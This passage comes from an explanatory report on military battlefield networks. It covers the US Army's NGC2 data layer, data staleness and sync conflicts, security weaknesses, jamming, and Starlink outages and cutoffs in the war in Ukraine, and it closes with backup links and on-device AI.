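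Many modern radios carry far more than 100 kbit/s. A good mesh radio can carry video at short range. ASDNews' *US Army Selects Persistent Systems to Deliver NGC2 Network* (2025) reports that the 4th Infantry Division's equipment includes networking radios of this kind. Long-range high-frequency radios, which are also part of NGC2, often carry only a few kilobits per second. Distance, hills and jamming reduce the capacity of all these radios. Commanders can switch between links, but each link has its own risks. Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, the 4th's commander, wants commanders to choose each day between satellites and 5G and to accept the risk themselves.

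Software can save capacity by sending less. If the 100 units reported every thirty seconds, they would use about 27 kbit/s instead of 80, but their reported positions could be half a minute old even when everything worked. Devices can also report only after moving a set distance, or receive only what concerns their own area. Margaret Palmieri, then a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office, told Breaking Defense (2024) that tools for headquarters staff don't suit combat units. Headquarters need huge amounts of information to write detailed plans over hours or days, while frontline commanders need much less but need it immediately.

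### How old is the symbol?

Distance adds little delay. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to go up to a geostationary satellite and back down, and far less through a low-orbit one. Queues and people add much more. Suppose the drone filmed the vehicle at 12:00, the staff spent three minutes checking the detection, the message queued for one minute, and the crew looked at the tablet a minute after it arrived. The crew would see a symbol that appeared one minute ago but shows where the vehicle was five minutes ago.

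The distance a vehicle may have moved since it was reported is its speed multiplied by the age of the report. At 10 metres per second (36 km/h), it can be 3,000 metres away after five minutes, anywhere in a circle of 28 square kilometres. After ten minutes the circle is four times as large. Even a ten-second-old position may be wrong by 100 metres, which is enough for a shell to miss. These distances are maximums, because vehicles follow roads and often stop, and this one may still be under the trees. Any error in the original position adds to these distances.

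For this calculation the tablet needs the time of the observation, and the time of arrival is a poor substitute. Anduril's programming guide, *Publish entities to Lattice*, includes a sample record of a person with both a "source update time" and an expiry time ten minutes later. In ten minutes, someone walking at 1.5 metres per second could cover 900 metres, and a vehicle at 10 metres per second could cover 6 kilometres. In another Anduril sample, a friendly drone's record expires ten days after it is created. We can't infer the Army's settings from these teaching examples, but they show that somebody has to choose how long records last for each kind of object.

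An expiry time allows a tablet to remove an old symbol without hearing from headquarters. TAK's message format includes a time after which a report counts as stale. If the expiry time is too short, a parked launcher disappears from the map while it is still there, and if it is too long, the map keeps showing vehicles that have gone. Fading the symbol, or drawing a circle around it that grows at the vehicle's likely speed, would avoid showing a position as certain until the moment it disappears.

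### When two copies disagree

The staleness rule covers a vehicle that moves while its record stays the same. Copies of the map can also diverge because people change them. Suppose a jammer cuts the link between the company's tablets and brigade. A lieutenant with binoculars corrects a label from "launcher" to "tractor", and an officer at brigade then opens the same record. Brigade's computer cannot receive the correction. It can either block the record until the link returns or show the old label, which may be wrong.

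When a network splits, each part must either stop accepting changes or risk holding a different picture from the others. Better programming cannot remove this choice, because neither side can receive the other's changes until the link is restored. The computer scientist Eric Brewer proposed this limit in 2000, and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved it in 2002. It is called the CAP theorem, after consistency, availability and partition tolerance. A bank may refuse a payment until it can check the balance, but a unit under fire can hardly stop updating its map, so military systems usually let copies of the map diverge and reconcile them later.

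Lattice works this way. Anduril describes a shared picture that "eventually becomes consistent between nodes" and advises programmers to build "local-first" applications that perform well on poor networks. "Eventually" sets no deadline, and the copies can match only after the updates have got through.

The system also needs a rule for conflicting changes. In Lattice, if several users override the same field concurrently, "the last writer wins", according to Docs.rs' programming reference *lattice-sdk 0.1.2*. Suppose the link fails at 12:00 and the lieutenant enters "tractor" at 12:04. At 12:09 an analyst at brigade, still studying video from 11:55, enters "launcher". When the link returns at 12:15, a simple last-writer rule puts "launcher" on every tablet, including the lieutenant's. All the copies then agree, but the better observation has been overwritten. If the system orders entries by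 the devices' own clocks, a clock that runs fast can also make an earlier entry win.

The Army may have set up other rules in NGC2. Giving each record one owner easily avoids some conflicts. For example, only the gun crew's device would report the gun's position. Target labels are harder to give a single owner, because they may need changes from analysts, observers and software. A system can keep both versions and ask a person to choose, though after a long break in the connection there may be hundreds of choices. It can also apply different rules to different records. An out-of-date map symbol is usually tolerable, but it makes sense to block a new strike approval until the system can check for a recent no-fire order.

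Reconnection has had at least one public test, in an exercise in early 2026. A cavalry squadron lost its connection to the division's cloud, continued to track the battle internally, and used mortars against a simulated jammer. Its commander, Lt. Col. Shawn Scott, said that once the connection returned, data flowed "seamlessly" in both directions, according to Defense One's *Army moves to link a full division with its next-gen C2 prototype* (2026). This is good evidence that NGC2 can exchange missed updates. Scott didn't mention whether people on both sides of the break had edited the same target, which would be a more demanding test.

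### What happened in the desert

NGC2 grew quickly after a battalion and its higher headquarters tried an early version in March 2025. The 4th Infantry Division then held a series of exercises called Ivy Sting, and by early 2026 it could fire six networked artillery pieces, up from one. Army testers who evaluated that stage found the transport equipment resilient and effective but, according to GAO, cautioned that it was "not stressed to the fullest capacity". They planned to examine next how the data layer and the cloud interact when communications are degraded. In May, at Ivy Mass, a team playing the enemy attacked the network with jamming and cyber operations.

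The largest test was Project Convergence Capstone 6, in the Mojave Desert in July 2026. AFCEA's *Army Establishes the Way Forward With NGC2 Ecosystem* (2026) reports that nearly 9,000 soldiers from six brigades took part and carried out more than 2,000 fire missions. Ellis told Axios for *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026) that the common visualisation was what really worked. Commanders could see where their soldiers were and where they believed the enemy was, which helped them fire and move faster. Soldiers at lower levels also found the live location tracking useful.

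Accounts of the connection differ. Welch said at a conference in August that it had remained strong despite persistent interference. DefenseScoop's reporter, who spent four days at the exercise and spoke to dozens of soldiers, heard about semi-frequent connectivity problems and about applications that didn't show all the data the soldiers needed. Some soldiers cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Both accounts may be right, because a network can be strong on average and still fail particular platoons. To settle the matter, the Army would have to publish how often each unit was connected and how old its data were. Welch also said that the time to target fell to "minutes to seconds," without specifying when the timing began.

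Lawrence (2026), in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*, reports that soldiers in the desert had new drones that did not yet connect to NGC2. A unit with such a drone has to pass on its sightings some other way, probably by voice or by typing them in. Until it does, they are missing from the shared map.

I Corps, the next user, will have a harder time connecting its units because they may be thousands of miles apart in the Pacific. The first $162.8 million of Anduril's new contract pays for extending the data layer to them. Equipping the first division cost more than $1 billion, and the Army wants to equip eleven divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. GAO found that the Army had neither a schedule showing which units would get the system each year nor an estimate of the full cost.

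### Who can see and change the data

A network that brings all data to every tablet needs strict rules about who may open what, and NGC2 did not have them at first. On 5 September 2025, seven weeks after the prototype award, Gabriele Chiulli, an Army technology official responsible for authorising the system, wrote an internal memo recommending that the Army treat it as "very high risk". BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* quotes the memo's main complaint: "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing." The Army also could not verify that the software was secure.

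Chiulli found that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or need. The system did not log users' actions. It also ran third-party applications that had not been through an Army security assessment. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three more each had over 200 vulnerabilities. Not all of those vulnerabilities would be usable in an attack, but nobody had yet assessed which were.

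These faults make one another worse. With open access, an enemy who steals one soldier's login can read everything. Without a log, investigators cannot find out what the intruder saw or changed, so they don't know which plans to cancel or which map records to distrust. Chiulli thought the likelihood of an enemy gaining lasting, undetected access justified the rating. *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) reports that the memo also criticised an apparent rush to add capabilities without proper oversight.

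Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. A Palantir spokesperson said that no vulnerabilities had been found in the Palantir platform, but the memo covered all of NGC2, including other companies' software. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, described the memo as part of a process that had helped the Army sort the vulnerabilities by urgency and mitigate them. Prototypes often have such faults, and an internal review caught these early, but soldiers were about to use this prototype in live-fire exercises.

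Welch says every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the Army's system, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. Scanning continues while the software is in use, and Army Cyber Command has carried out its own assessments. In recent testing, monitoring tools flagged one application's odd behavior and quarantined it while investigators checked for an attacker, so the Army can now see at least some of what happens on the network.

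It is less certain that the Army has solved the access problem. The usual remedy is attribute-based access control, in which software compares a user's clearance, role and unit with labels on each piece of data. GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2* quotes Lt. Gen. Jeth Rey, the Army's senior communications officer, describing this as something the Army still wanted to achieve. The officials who spoke to Axios in summer 2026 talked about scans and quarantine but did not say whether every user's access now depends on clearance and need, or whether the system records each user's actions.

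Security measures also have to work for a soldier in a moving vehicle. Ellis said that an earlier version of the tablet software made troops repeatedly enter long, complex passwords while wearing combat gloves. Commanders persuaded the suppliers to replace this with a single login and further checks that run in the background. People who can't get into a system under fire will find a way around it, so the change may well have improved security. It also makes the background checks more important, because anyone who picks up a tablet that is still logged in could use it.

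### Captured tablets and false reports

Russia has tried to exploit Ukrainian soldiers' devices. In August 2023 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said it had blocked Russian military hackers who planned to use tablets captured on the battlefield to enter Ukrainian command networks. Later that month, cyber agencies from the United States, Britain and allied countries published an analysis of malware that could search Ukrainian troops' Android devices for military information and send it out. The agencies rated the malware as low to medium in sophistication, so such attacks may not require exceptional tools.

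The damage is difficult to measure, and an earlier case shows the risk of guessing. In December 2016 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that Russian hackers had spread an infected copy of a Ukrainian artillery app, and linked this to the loss of more than 80 per cent of Ukraine's D-30 howitzers. The research institute whose figures CrowdStrike had used objected, and in 2017 the company lowered the estimate to between 15 and 20 per cent. Ukraine's defence ministry denied that the app had caused such losses. Guns are lost for many reasons, and finding infected software on a phone does not prove that anyone used it to locate a gun.

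A captured tablet can expose its stored copy of the map, and it may also hold credentials that let the enemy read fresh data or send reports. Encryption and short-lived logins reduce both risks, as does cancelling the device's access as soon as its unit reports the loss. A tablet that stores more data works better without a connection but reveals more if captured. Limiting each tablet to data for its own area and task is a sensible compromise that also saves radio capacity.

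False reports may do more harm than stolen ones. A false enemy position could draw fire onto an empty field or an occupied house, while a false friendly position could make headquarters hold its fire. A digital signature proves which device sent a message, but it can't show who was holding the device or whether the report is true. It also can't catch honest mistakes, such as a coordinate mistyped by a tired observer with a valid login.

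The data layer distributes a false report as efficiently as a true one. If a second application copies the report and publishes it under its own name, staff can mistake the two for independent confirmation, just as they can with two reports from one drone video. Lattice's sample records include a field for the data's source, which would help staff trace a false report and find everything that came from it. They could then delete it at headquarters, but a tablet that is out of contact will keep showing it until the link returns or the record expires.

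## What happens when the link to headquarters is cut

When the link to headquarters fails, a crew has to rely on the last map stored on its tablet. How long this lasts depends on the cause. Jamming, shelling, hacking, a bad software update or a supplier's decision can all stop the map from updating, and soldiers at the front can do little about most of these.

### Five ways to lose a link

A jammer transmits noise on the frequency that a receiver is using. The strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so the jammer's position matters as much as its power. Suppose the gun crew's radio is 10 kilometres from its relay, and an enemy jammer of equal power is 5 kilometres beyond the crew. At the crew's radio, the noise is four times as strong as the relay's signal. At the relay, 15 kilometres from the jammer, the crew's signal is still more than twice as strong as the noise.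 Headquarters can therefore keep receiving the gun's position while the crew receives nothing, and the only sign of trouble is that the crew doesn't acknowledge new targets.

Starlink, SpaceX's network of low-orbit satellites, is harder to jam because its terminals mostly pick up signals from the sky, but jamming it is still possible. Serhii Beskrestnov, an electronic-warfare specialist who advises the Ukrainian government, says that Russia is fielding more Starlink jammers and camouflaging them, according to Mukhina's *The days are long gone when EW complex looked like six trailers* (2026). He suggests that each one covers about 25 square kilometres, a circle with a radius of 2.8 kilometres. Russia would need at least 220 to cover a strip 5 kilometres deep along a front of 1,100 kilometres. Placing them where they matter most, for example around a bridge or ahead of an assault, is more practical.

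A shell can cut the link by breaking an antenna, a cable or the vehicle that relays a platoon's messages, and somebody then has to carry a replacement forward. A power cut also breaks the link once the batteries run down. The damage may also be far from the front, as when Iran struck at commercial data centres in the Gulf.

A cyberattack can disable equipment in thousands of places at once, including places that no shell could reach. A software fault at the provider can do the same without any enemy involvement. When the provider cuts a user off, troops at the front cannot repair the link, because the terminal still works but the provider has blocked its access to the network. The provider can cut off users by account, area or even speed.

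Troops in a dugout can find it hard to tell these causes apart. When Ukrainian drones began losing their satellite connection in October 2026, crews had to keep testing how fast the drones could fly before it dropped, as a member of one drone brigade explained in Kuragina's *Tethered to Starlink* (2026).

### How a working radio gives away its position

Encryption hides the contents of a message but not the transmission itself. Two enemy receivers a few kilometres apart can each measure the direction of the signal, and the sender is where the two lines cross. An error of one degree shifts a line by about 175 metres at 10 kilometres and 350 metres at 20. Receivers with synchronised clocks can also compare when the signal arrived. A difference of one microsecond means the sender is 300 metres closer to one receiver than to the other. Either method locates the sender accurately enough for a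 drone crew to search the area.

A tablet that reports its position every ten seconds gives the enemy 360 chances an hour to take a bearing. Reporting every thirty seconds cuts that to 120. A crew that stops transmitting is safest from direction finders, but headquarters no longer knows where it is.

A satellite terminal sends a narrow beam upwards, so it is harder to locate from the ground, but a drone can see the dish. The Insider's *No connection* (2026) quotes a Russian complaint that a bulky Russian-made dish heats up and signals "There are people here, shoot here". A Ukrainian military expert told the outlet that such dishes often give away company and battalion command posts. Few Russian units have one, so a dish suggests a place worth hitting. When almost every trench was online through Starlink, a terminal was much weaker evidence of a headquarters.

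Jammers have the same weakness, because they only work while they transmit.

### Chains, backups and shared parts

The record of the vehicle under the trees passes through a server, a satellite link, a relay vehicle, a radio and a tablet. If each part works 99 per cent of the time and fails independently of the others, all five work at once about 95 per cent of the time (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951). The crew is then without a link for an average of about 71 minutes a day, compared with about 14 minutes if the link depended on only one part.

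Backup links make it more likely that a unit can reach headquarters. If a unit has two independent links that each work 90 per cent of the time, both are down at once only 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). The unit then has at least one working link 99 per cent of the time, the same as with a single link that works 99 per cent of the time.

That calculation is wrong if both paths depend on the same satellite service. Suppose the service works 95 per cent of the time and the paths' other failures are independent. Each path is still available 90 per cent of the time, but a failure of the satellite service cuts both. The table compares the arrangements.

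| Arrangement | Available | Average time without a link |
|---|---|---|
| One part at 99% | 99% | 14 minutes a day |
| Five parts in a chain, each at 99% | 95.1% | 71 minutes a day |
| One path at 90% | 90% | 144 minutes a day |
| Two independent paths, each at 90% | 99% | 14 minutes a day |
| Two paths at 90% that share a satellite service at 95% | 94.7% | 76 minutes a day |

Real systems often share parts in ways their users may not notice. Starshield, the military-grade version of Starlink, uses the Starlink satellites as its backbone, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). A unit with both kinds of terminal therefore has no backup if the satellites or SpaceX's central software fail. Users of Russia's Yamal satellites need a code to set up the dish, and one frustrated reviewer complained of having to look it up on the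 internet.

Average availability figures also don't show when failures happen. A service that fails for two and a half hours in a year is 99.97 per cent available, which most buyers would accept. But those hours may all come in one night and affect every unit at once, and an enemy who causes the failure can choose when it happens.

### Viasat, February 2022

The following cases show what units lose when their connection fails. Nobody measured AI performance in them, but AI detections travel to tablets over the same kinds of connection, so a system like Delta or NGC2 has the same weakness however accurate its detections are.

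Early on 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers attacked KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat and used by the Ukrainian military. Viasat later explained that the intruders entered through a misconfigured remote-access device, reached the part of the network that manages modems, and sent commands that overwrote essential data in the modems' memory. The attack disabled tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and the rest of Europe but did not damage the satellite. Operators in Germany lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines. Viasat restored some modems remotely and shipped almost 30,000 replacements over the following weeks. In May the United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia for the attack.

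The effect on the fighting is uncertain. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, first described the attack as a huge loss of communications at the start of the war. Later that year he said the military had used satellite links mainly as a backup to landlines, which still worked. If so, the military could still communicate over a path that did not depend on the satellite network.

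The first Starlink terminals reached Ukraine four days after the attack. Kuragina puts the total at about 47,000 in December 2023 and 200,000 by autumn 2025, only half of them bought through official channels. Starlink began as an emergency replacement and became the main way to pass intelligence, watch drone video and link command posts. One Ukrainian artillery soldier said that live drone video let the unit start observing a target and open fire within three to five minutes. Without it, gunners depend on relayed coordinates, which is slower and less accurate.

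### The outage of 24 July 2025

On the evening of 24 July 2025, an internal software failure at Starlink knocked tens of thousands of users offline around the world. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, wrote at 10:41 p.m. that Starlink was down "across the entire front", and later wrote that it was back by about 1:05 a.m. Those times, from a Reuters report in The Standard, match the official estimate that the outage lasted about two and a half hours.

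Drone crews flew combat missions without video and used strike drones for reconnaissance. Some units postponed missions. Oleksandr Dmitriev, who founded a system that collects video from thousands of Ukrainian drone crews, told Reuters that without the internet "the ability to conduct combat operations is practically gone". Brovdi's account of missions that went ahead suggests this is too strong, at least for one night. Dmitriev was also arguing for local networks that don't need the internet, and the outage supported his argument.

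Nobody has published a count of the missions or lives lost because of the outage. Russian troops were also using Starlink widely by then, so they were probably cut off too. Neither side could have planned to exploit a fault it didn't expect. The next big interruption affected only one side.

### SpaceX cuts off Russian units, February 2026

Russian units had been getting Starlink terminals through third countries, and in late 2025 they began fitting them to attack drones. The Molniya, a cheap drone made partly of plywood and foam, normally has a range of about 30 kilometres. With Starlink, operators could steer it by live video towards moving trucks on a highway much further behind the front, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026). On 27 January 2026 Russian drones hit a passenger train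 in the Kharkiv region, killing at least five people, and Ukraine asked SpaceX for help.

The restrictions came in stages. By 31 January, terminals in Ukraine were losing their signal above 90 kilometres an hour. On 2 February the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a "whitelist" of registered terminals, and soldiers sent in their details through Delta. SpaceX cut off unregistered terminals on 5 February, according to *Russians cut off from the Starlink system*, an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW. Beskrestnov reported that the vast majority of Ukrainian users had registered in time.

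This is close to a natural experiment, because Russian units lost a service that Ukrainian units kept, and no researcher arranged it. The results at first looked dramatic. Ukraine's General Staff recorded 338 combat engagements on 1 February, but no more than 200 on any day from 2 to 8 February. Between 11 and 15 February Ukraine regained 201 square kilometres, its fastest advance since the counteroffensive of June 2023, according to an AFP analysis in BSS's *Ukraine made fastest battlefield gain in 2.5 years last week* (2026). NATO officials linked the gains directly to the shutdown.

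### Did the block win back the ground?

The fall in assaults is weak evidence of the cutoff's effect. The Insider, which reports the figures, adds that engagements averaged about 180 a day across January and February, so 338 was exceptionally high and just under 200 was ordinary. The fall also began on 2 February, three days before SpaceX cut off the unregistered terminals.

The territorial figure depends on who held the land beforehand. In AFP's breakdown, Kyiv and military analysts agreed that Russia had controlled 72 of the 201 square kilometres, while Moscow had only claimed the other 129. The Insider gives a more cautious estimate of 49 square kilometres for two southern sectors. Some Ukrainian soldiers found the news absurd. One from the Aidar battalion told Gwara Media that settlements reported as newly liberated had been under Ukrainian control for two months, and an officer said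 units were only improving their positions. The Ukrainian mapping group DeepState disputed the early reports, saying the towns had been in a grey zone that Russia never captured.

Measuring how fast Russia advanced avoids part of this problem. The Institute for the Study of War counted 141 square kilometres of Russian gains in the last week of January and 74 from 8 to 14 February, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine pushes Russian forces back, no defense collapse on front predicted* (2026). Gains fell by almost half between those weeks, but weekly gains had fluctuated widely since November.

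Ukraine had also moved large forces to the south before the advance. Kyiv helped arrange the block, so its commanders could have timed their attacks to follow it. If they did, the effect of the block cannot be separated from that of the extra brigades. Other parts of the front offer a rough comparison, because Russian units everywhere lost Starlink at about the same time. OSW describes Russian troops still advancing south-east of Sloviansk, in Kostiantynivka and around Kupiansk in early February. Losing Starlink therefore probably did the most damage where Ukraine had enough troops nearby to take advantage of it.

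The Russian authorities were also restricting Telegram, a messaging app that many of their own units used for coordination. Losing satellite internet made Telegram even harder to reach. A blogger's complaint about chaos at the front could reflect the restrictions, the loss of satellite internet, or both.

Most of the witnesses had an interest in the answer. Kyiv wanted to show that the block worked. Russia's deputy defence minister, Alexei Krivoruchko, insisted that it had not affected the drone forces at all. Pro-war Russian bloggers are more persuasive because they contradicted their own ministry. One of them, Alexander Sladkov, wrote that control over parts of the front had returned to its 2022 level, and another reported that most command posts had no video. But such bloggers also campaign for better equipment, which gives them a reason to describe shortages vividly.

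The clearest evidence comes from the drones that needed Starlink in flight. Rubikon, a Russian drone unit that had regularly published videos of strikes far behind the front, posted none in the first weeks of February. Ukrainian soldiers noticed that Molniya drones had stopped attacking supply routes in the Dnipropetrovsk region, and one unit saw far fewer reconnaissance flights. These changes fit a speed limit and a block on terminals, and extra Ukrainian brigades in the south would not explain them. The Institute for the Study of War also concluded that the block was reducing Russia's ability to hit distant supply lines, though it did not expect the wider air campaign to stop. The institute was more cautious about the ground regained, saying only that Ukraine was "likely leveraging" the block.

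### How quickly Russian forces adapted

Some replacements arrived within days. Beskrestnov said that by 9 February Russia had begun mass deliveries of terminals for its own Yamal and Express satellites and was relying more on mesh networks to guide drones. Other units laid fibre-optic cable, put up chains of Wi-Fi antennas or returned to field telephones. Ukrainian drone operators then hunted the antennas near Pokrovsk.

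The substitutes were worse than Starlink. Yamal's satellites orbit much higher, which adds delay, and the dish loses its signal if wind or snow shifts it. Soldiers complained of paying 6,000 roubles for 50 gigabytes, enough for about 55 hours of a single video stream at 2 megabits per second, but users said the connection was barely good enough to send a message. Only higher headquarters then had full internet access, and many forward units went back to voice communication.

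Some Russians tried to get back onto Starlink by paying Ukrainians to register terminals, and one Russian drone channel claimed to know of 200 successful cases. Ukrainian hackers set up fake registration services on Telegram, and soldiers trying to reconnect gave them almost $6,000 in fees and the locations of nearly 2,500 Russian terminals.

Ukrainians estimated in February that Russia would need up to six months to rebuild its command links. Nine months later, it had its own partial replacement. Ukrainian military intelligence says Russia now uses its new Rassvet satellites for military communications over Ukraine, according to Flynn's *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine* (2026). Militarnyi's *Defence Intelligence of Ukraine* (2026) reports that the network also makes strike drones more accurate. Analysts quoted in Kirichenko's *As Starlink Falters for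 Ukraine, Russia's Rival Rassvet Network Is Already Flying* (2026) call the network small, slow to launch and partly broken. The block weakened Russia's command links for some months, but it also gave Russia a strong reason to stop depending on an American company.

### Ukraine meets the same problem

On 14 October 2026 Ukrainian drones using Starshield began losing their connection above about 160 kilometres an hour. The next day the limit fell to between 60 and 80, and a day later it rose again, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026). A speed limit doesn't affect a dish in a trench, but a limit of 60 kilometres an hour also cuts off a command vehicle driving faster than that on an open road.

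On the first day, an open-source project recorded 71 per cent fewer hits on Russian equipment than its average for the previous month, and one commander reported losing more than $1 million worth of drones in the first night. A single day proves little, and if the project relies on drone video, a broken link could also prevent successful hits from being recorded. Still, these strikes depended directly on the link, so the figure is easier to interpret than the February figures in square kilometres.

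Service returned on 24 October, but on 12 November President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the speed limits were back. The next day he said they covered the whole front line and occupied territory (The Straits Times, *Zelenskiy says restrictions still in place on Starshield, hampering operations inside Ukraine*, 2026). Military sources later said that they applied only over occupied territory, where they caused heavy drone losses and forced units to cancel missions (Myronyshena, *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*, 2026). Interceptor drones flying at 160 kilometres an hour also have trouble catching Russia's jet-powered attack drones.

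It is still unclear who gave the order. Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters in October that it came from inside the White House, when President Trump was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian refineries. A senior US official replied that the president had never made such a request. Musk says the US government controls Starshield. He admits restricting only the civilian service (Vivdych, *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?*, 2026). Kyiv says SpaceX cited a technical issue. SpaceX called the November reports "false" (Cook, *Europe and US on collision course over Starshield*, 2026). On 1 December a senior NATO official still could not say who was making the decisions (The New Voice of Ukraine, *NATO confused about what is going on with Starshield in Ukraine*, 2026).

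SpaceX had restricted Ukraine's use of Starlink before. In February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company was limiting Ukraine's ability to control attack drones through the network. Starshield was supposed to meet military needs under government contracts, but those contracts are mainly with the Pentagon, so Ukraine does not control the military service it gained. Kuragina expects an independent satellite network to take years to build. Until then, Ukrainian units will have to combine several kinds of link and use drones that can do more without one.

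## How forward units keep working without headquarters

A gun crew that loses its main link can switch to another if it has a plan and the equipment to do so. When every link to headquarters is down, the crew can still exchange data with its neighbours, use what is already on its devices, and act on the orders it has. Armies are working on all of these remedies but have published few measurements of how effective they are.

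### Ranked backup links

Soldiers rank a unit's links in a PACE (primary, alternate, contingency and emergency) plan. The unit uses the first link until it fails, then moves down the list. An invented plan for the gun crew might look like this.

| Rank | Link | What gets through | What is likely to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Satellite terminal on a vehicle | Map updates, pictures, some video | Jamming, heat, the provider |
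| Alternate | Mesh radio to the company, then cable to brigade | Map updates, small pictures | A broken relay or cable |
| Contingency | Long-range high-frequency radio | Voice and short texts | Jamming, changes in the upper atmosphere |
| Emergency | Messenger on a motorcycle | Anything on paper or a memory card, but late | Drones, distance |

Each step down the list costs the crew some information, so the plan should also list which messages to drop first.

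Both ends also have to switch links at about the same time, which is difficult if jamming blocks messages in only one direction. A simple remedy is for headquarters to send a short test message every few minutes. If the crew doesn't answer, or hears no test message, both sides move to the next link.

Soldiers have a harder time knowing what to do when a link degrades than when it fails completely. At Ivy Mass, the 4th Infantry Division's exercise in May 2026, the opposing force partially jammed one unit. The soldiers concluded that they weren't being jammed, tried to repair their equipment, and left their counter-jamming gear unused, according to Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army's efforts to jam its own forces* (2026). Lt. Col. John Brasher, who commanded the opposing force, said partial jamming worked better than shutting the network down, because a brigade soon finds ways around a complete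 outage. The Army has known about the problem for years. Pomerleau (2018) reported a call for an alert that would tell soldiers when they were under electronic attack. Algorithms now in development for NGC2 are supposed to distinguish jamming from an ordinary fault.

### Mesh radios, satellites and cable

In a mesh network, every radio can pass on its neighbours' messages. If a shell destroys one vehicle, the software looks for a route through another. Suppose a gun crew's radio can reach three neighbours, and each link works 80 per cent of the time. If the links fail independently, the crew is cut off 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). A jammer close to the crew could block all three at once, so the real figure is probably higher. Relaying also uses shared capacity and battery power, and every relay is another transmitter for the enemy to find.

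A mesh network can also split into islands, where units can reach others on their own island but not those elsewhere. A gun crew and a drone team on the same island can still find and hit a target without a link to brigade headquarters, if their software allows it. Many applications send everything through a server, so two tablets in the same trench can't exchange a position when the server is out of reach. Defense One's *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running* (2026) describes a product from Ditto that connects phones, radios and drones directly, using Bluetooth and Wi-Fi as well as military radios. The Marine Corps has agreed to evaluate it, and Ditto has already experimented with US special operations and Nordic forces, but the article gives no results.

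A second satellite provider protects a unit against the first one's outages and decisions, as long as the two don't share satellites. According to GAO, the Army's equipment includes antennas for both low-orbit and geostationary satellites, and satellite links designed to resist jamming. The 25th Infantry Division has also tried a private 5G network, which needs no satellite to connect units within its range. The U.S. Army's *Technical firsts in INDOPACOM prove viability of Army 5G for NGC2* (2026) reports that soldiers in Hawaii used it to complete a simulated howitzer mission.

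The Army prefers to buy much of this equipment commercially, partly because of the price. Welch, who buys NGC2 for the Army, estimates that equipping a division costs roughly 50 to 75 per cent less than it did with older command systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Wet tees on Starlink* (2026). Some Starlink terminals carried less data when they overheated in the Mojave in July, but low prices still matter a great deal for resilience because they let a unit keep spares. Capt. Josiah Turner, a US signal officer who advised Ukraine's forces, said they lose more than 3,000 handheld radios and 300 Starlink terminals a month, according to DefenseScoop's *Back from Ukraine support mission*.

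Fibre and wire avoid jamming and give direction finders no signal to measure. But they take time to lay, and shells and vehicles cut them. A unit that moves has to leave them behind or reel them in. Turner and a fellow officer warned that sensors in space can spot exposed cable, so soldiers need to bury it. Cable therefore suits a dug-in command post better than a gun crew that moves after every few shots.

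Raising an antenna can also replace a relay. Over flat ground, the distance to the radio horizon in kilometres is about 4.1 times the square root of the antenna's height in metres. An antenna at 2 metres has a horizon of about 6 kilometres, and one at 100 metres about 41. GAO's list of Army equipment includes tethered drones that raise antennas for this reason. But enemy receivers up to 41 kilometres away may also detect the signal from an antenna at 100 metres.

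### Data and AI models on the device

A crew's tablet should hold the map of its area, the last known friendly positions, the no-fire zones, the current orders and the software that calculates how to aim before the crew loses contact. NGC2's hub vehicles can run the larger applications. The prototype ran only on computers in the field in its first exercise and added the cloud in its second, according to Anduril's *How NGC2 Is Expanding the Battlefield Network at Ivy Sting 2* (2025). By Ivy Mass the network had more than 130 field computers and over 2,500 soldiers' devices, up from about ten devices one exercise earlier, according to the manufacturer's own account in MilitaryLeak's *How Team Anduril and US Army Took Lattice Across the 4th Infantry* (2026). These figures don't measure how long a platoon can work with the equipment alone.

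AI models can run on the device that uses them, which engineers call edge AI. CSIS's *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security* explains that a drone with its own detector can label objects in its video without sending the video anywhere. The device needs enough memory to hold the model, which is roughly the number of parameters (the values the model learned in training) multiplied by the space each one takes. A small detector with 10 million parameters of one byte each needs 10 megabytes, which any phone can hold. A language model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each with some loss of accuracy, needs 4 gigabytes, which would take up much of a tablet's memory. One with 400 billion parameters needs 200 gigabytes at the same compression, so it has to run in a vehicle or a data centre.

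Power is the next limit. If analysing video draws 10 watts, a tablet's 30 watt-hour battery lasts three hours, and less than that because the screen and radio also draw power.

Updating a model may be the hardest part. Over a radio net with 20 spare kilobits per second, the 10-megabyte detector would take a little over an hour to send, and the 4-gigabyte language model about eighteen and a half days. Anduril says soldiers at Ivy Mass could push software updates to all 2,500 devices remotely, but that requires good links. A unit with poor links has to update before it leaves or wait for a memory card. Latent AI advertises tools for retraining models in the field within minutes, using data operators gather there. Without such tools, a detector that performs worse in the first snow will stay that way until contact returns, so the crew should be able to see how old the model is and switch it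 off.

A local model has less data than one at headquarters. It can analyse a drone's video, but it can't compare a vehicle in that video with a recent satellite image that never reached the unit. The missing image doesn't make a detector worse at recognising a launcher. Asking a language model to summarise the enemy's position is riskier, because it may invent the missing information. Narrow jobs such as detection and aiming are therefore the safest to move onto a tablet.

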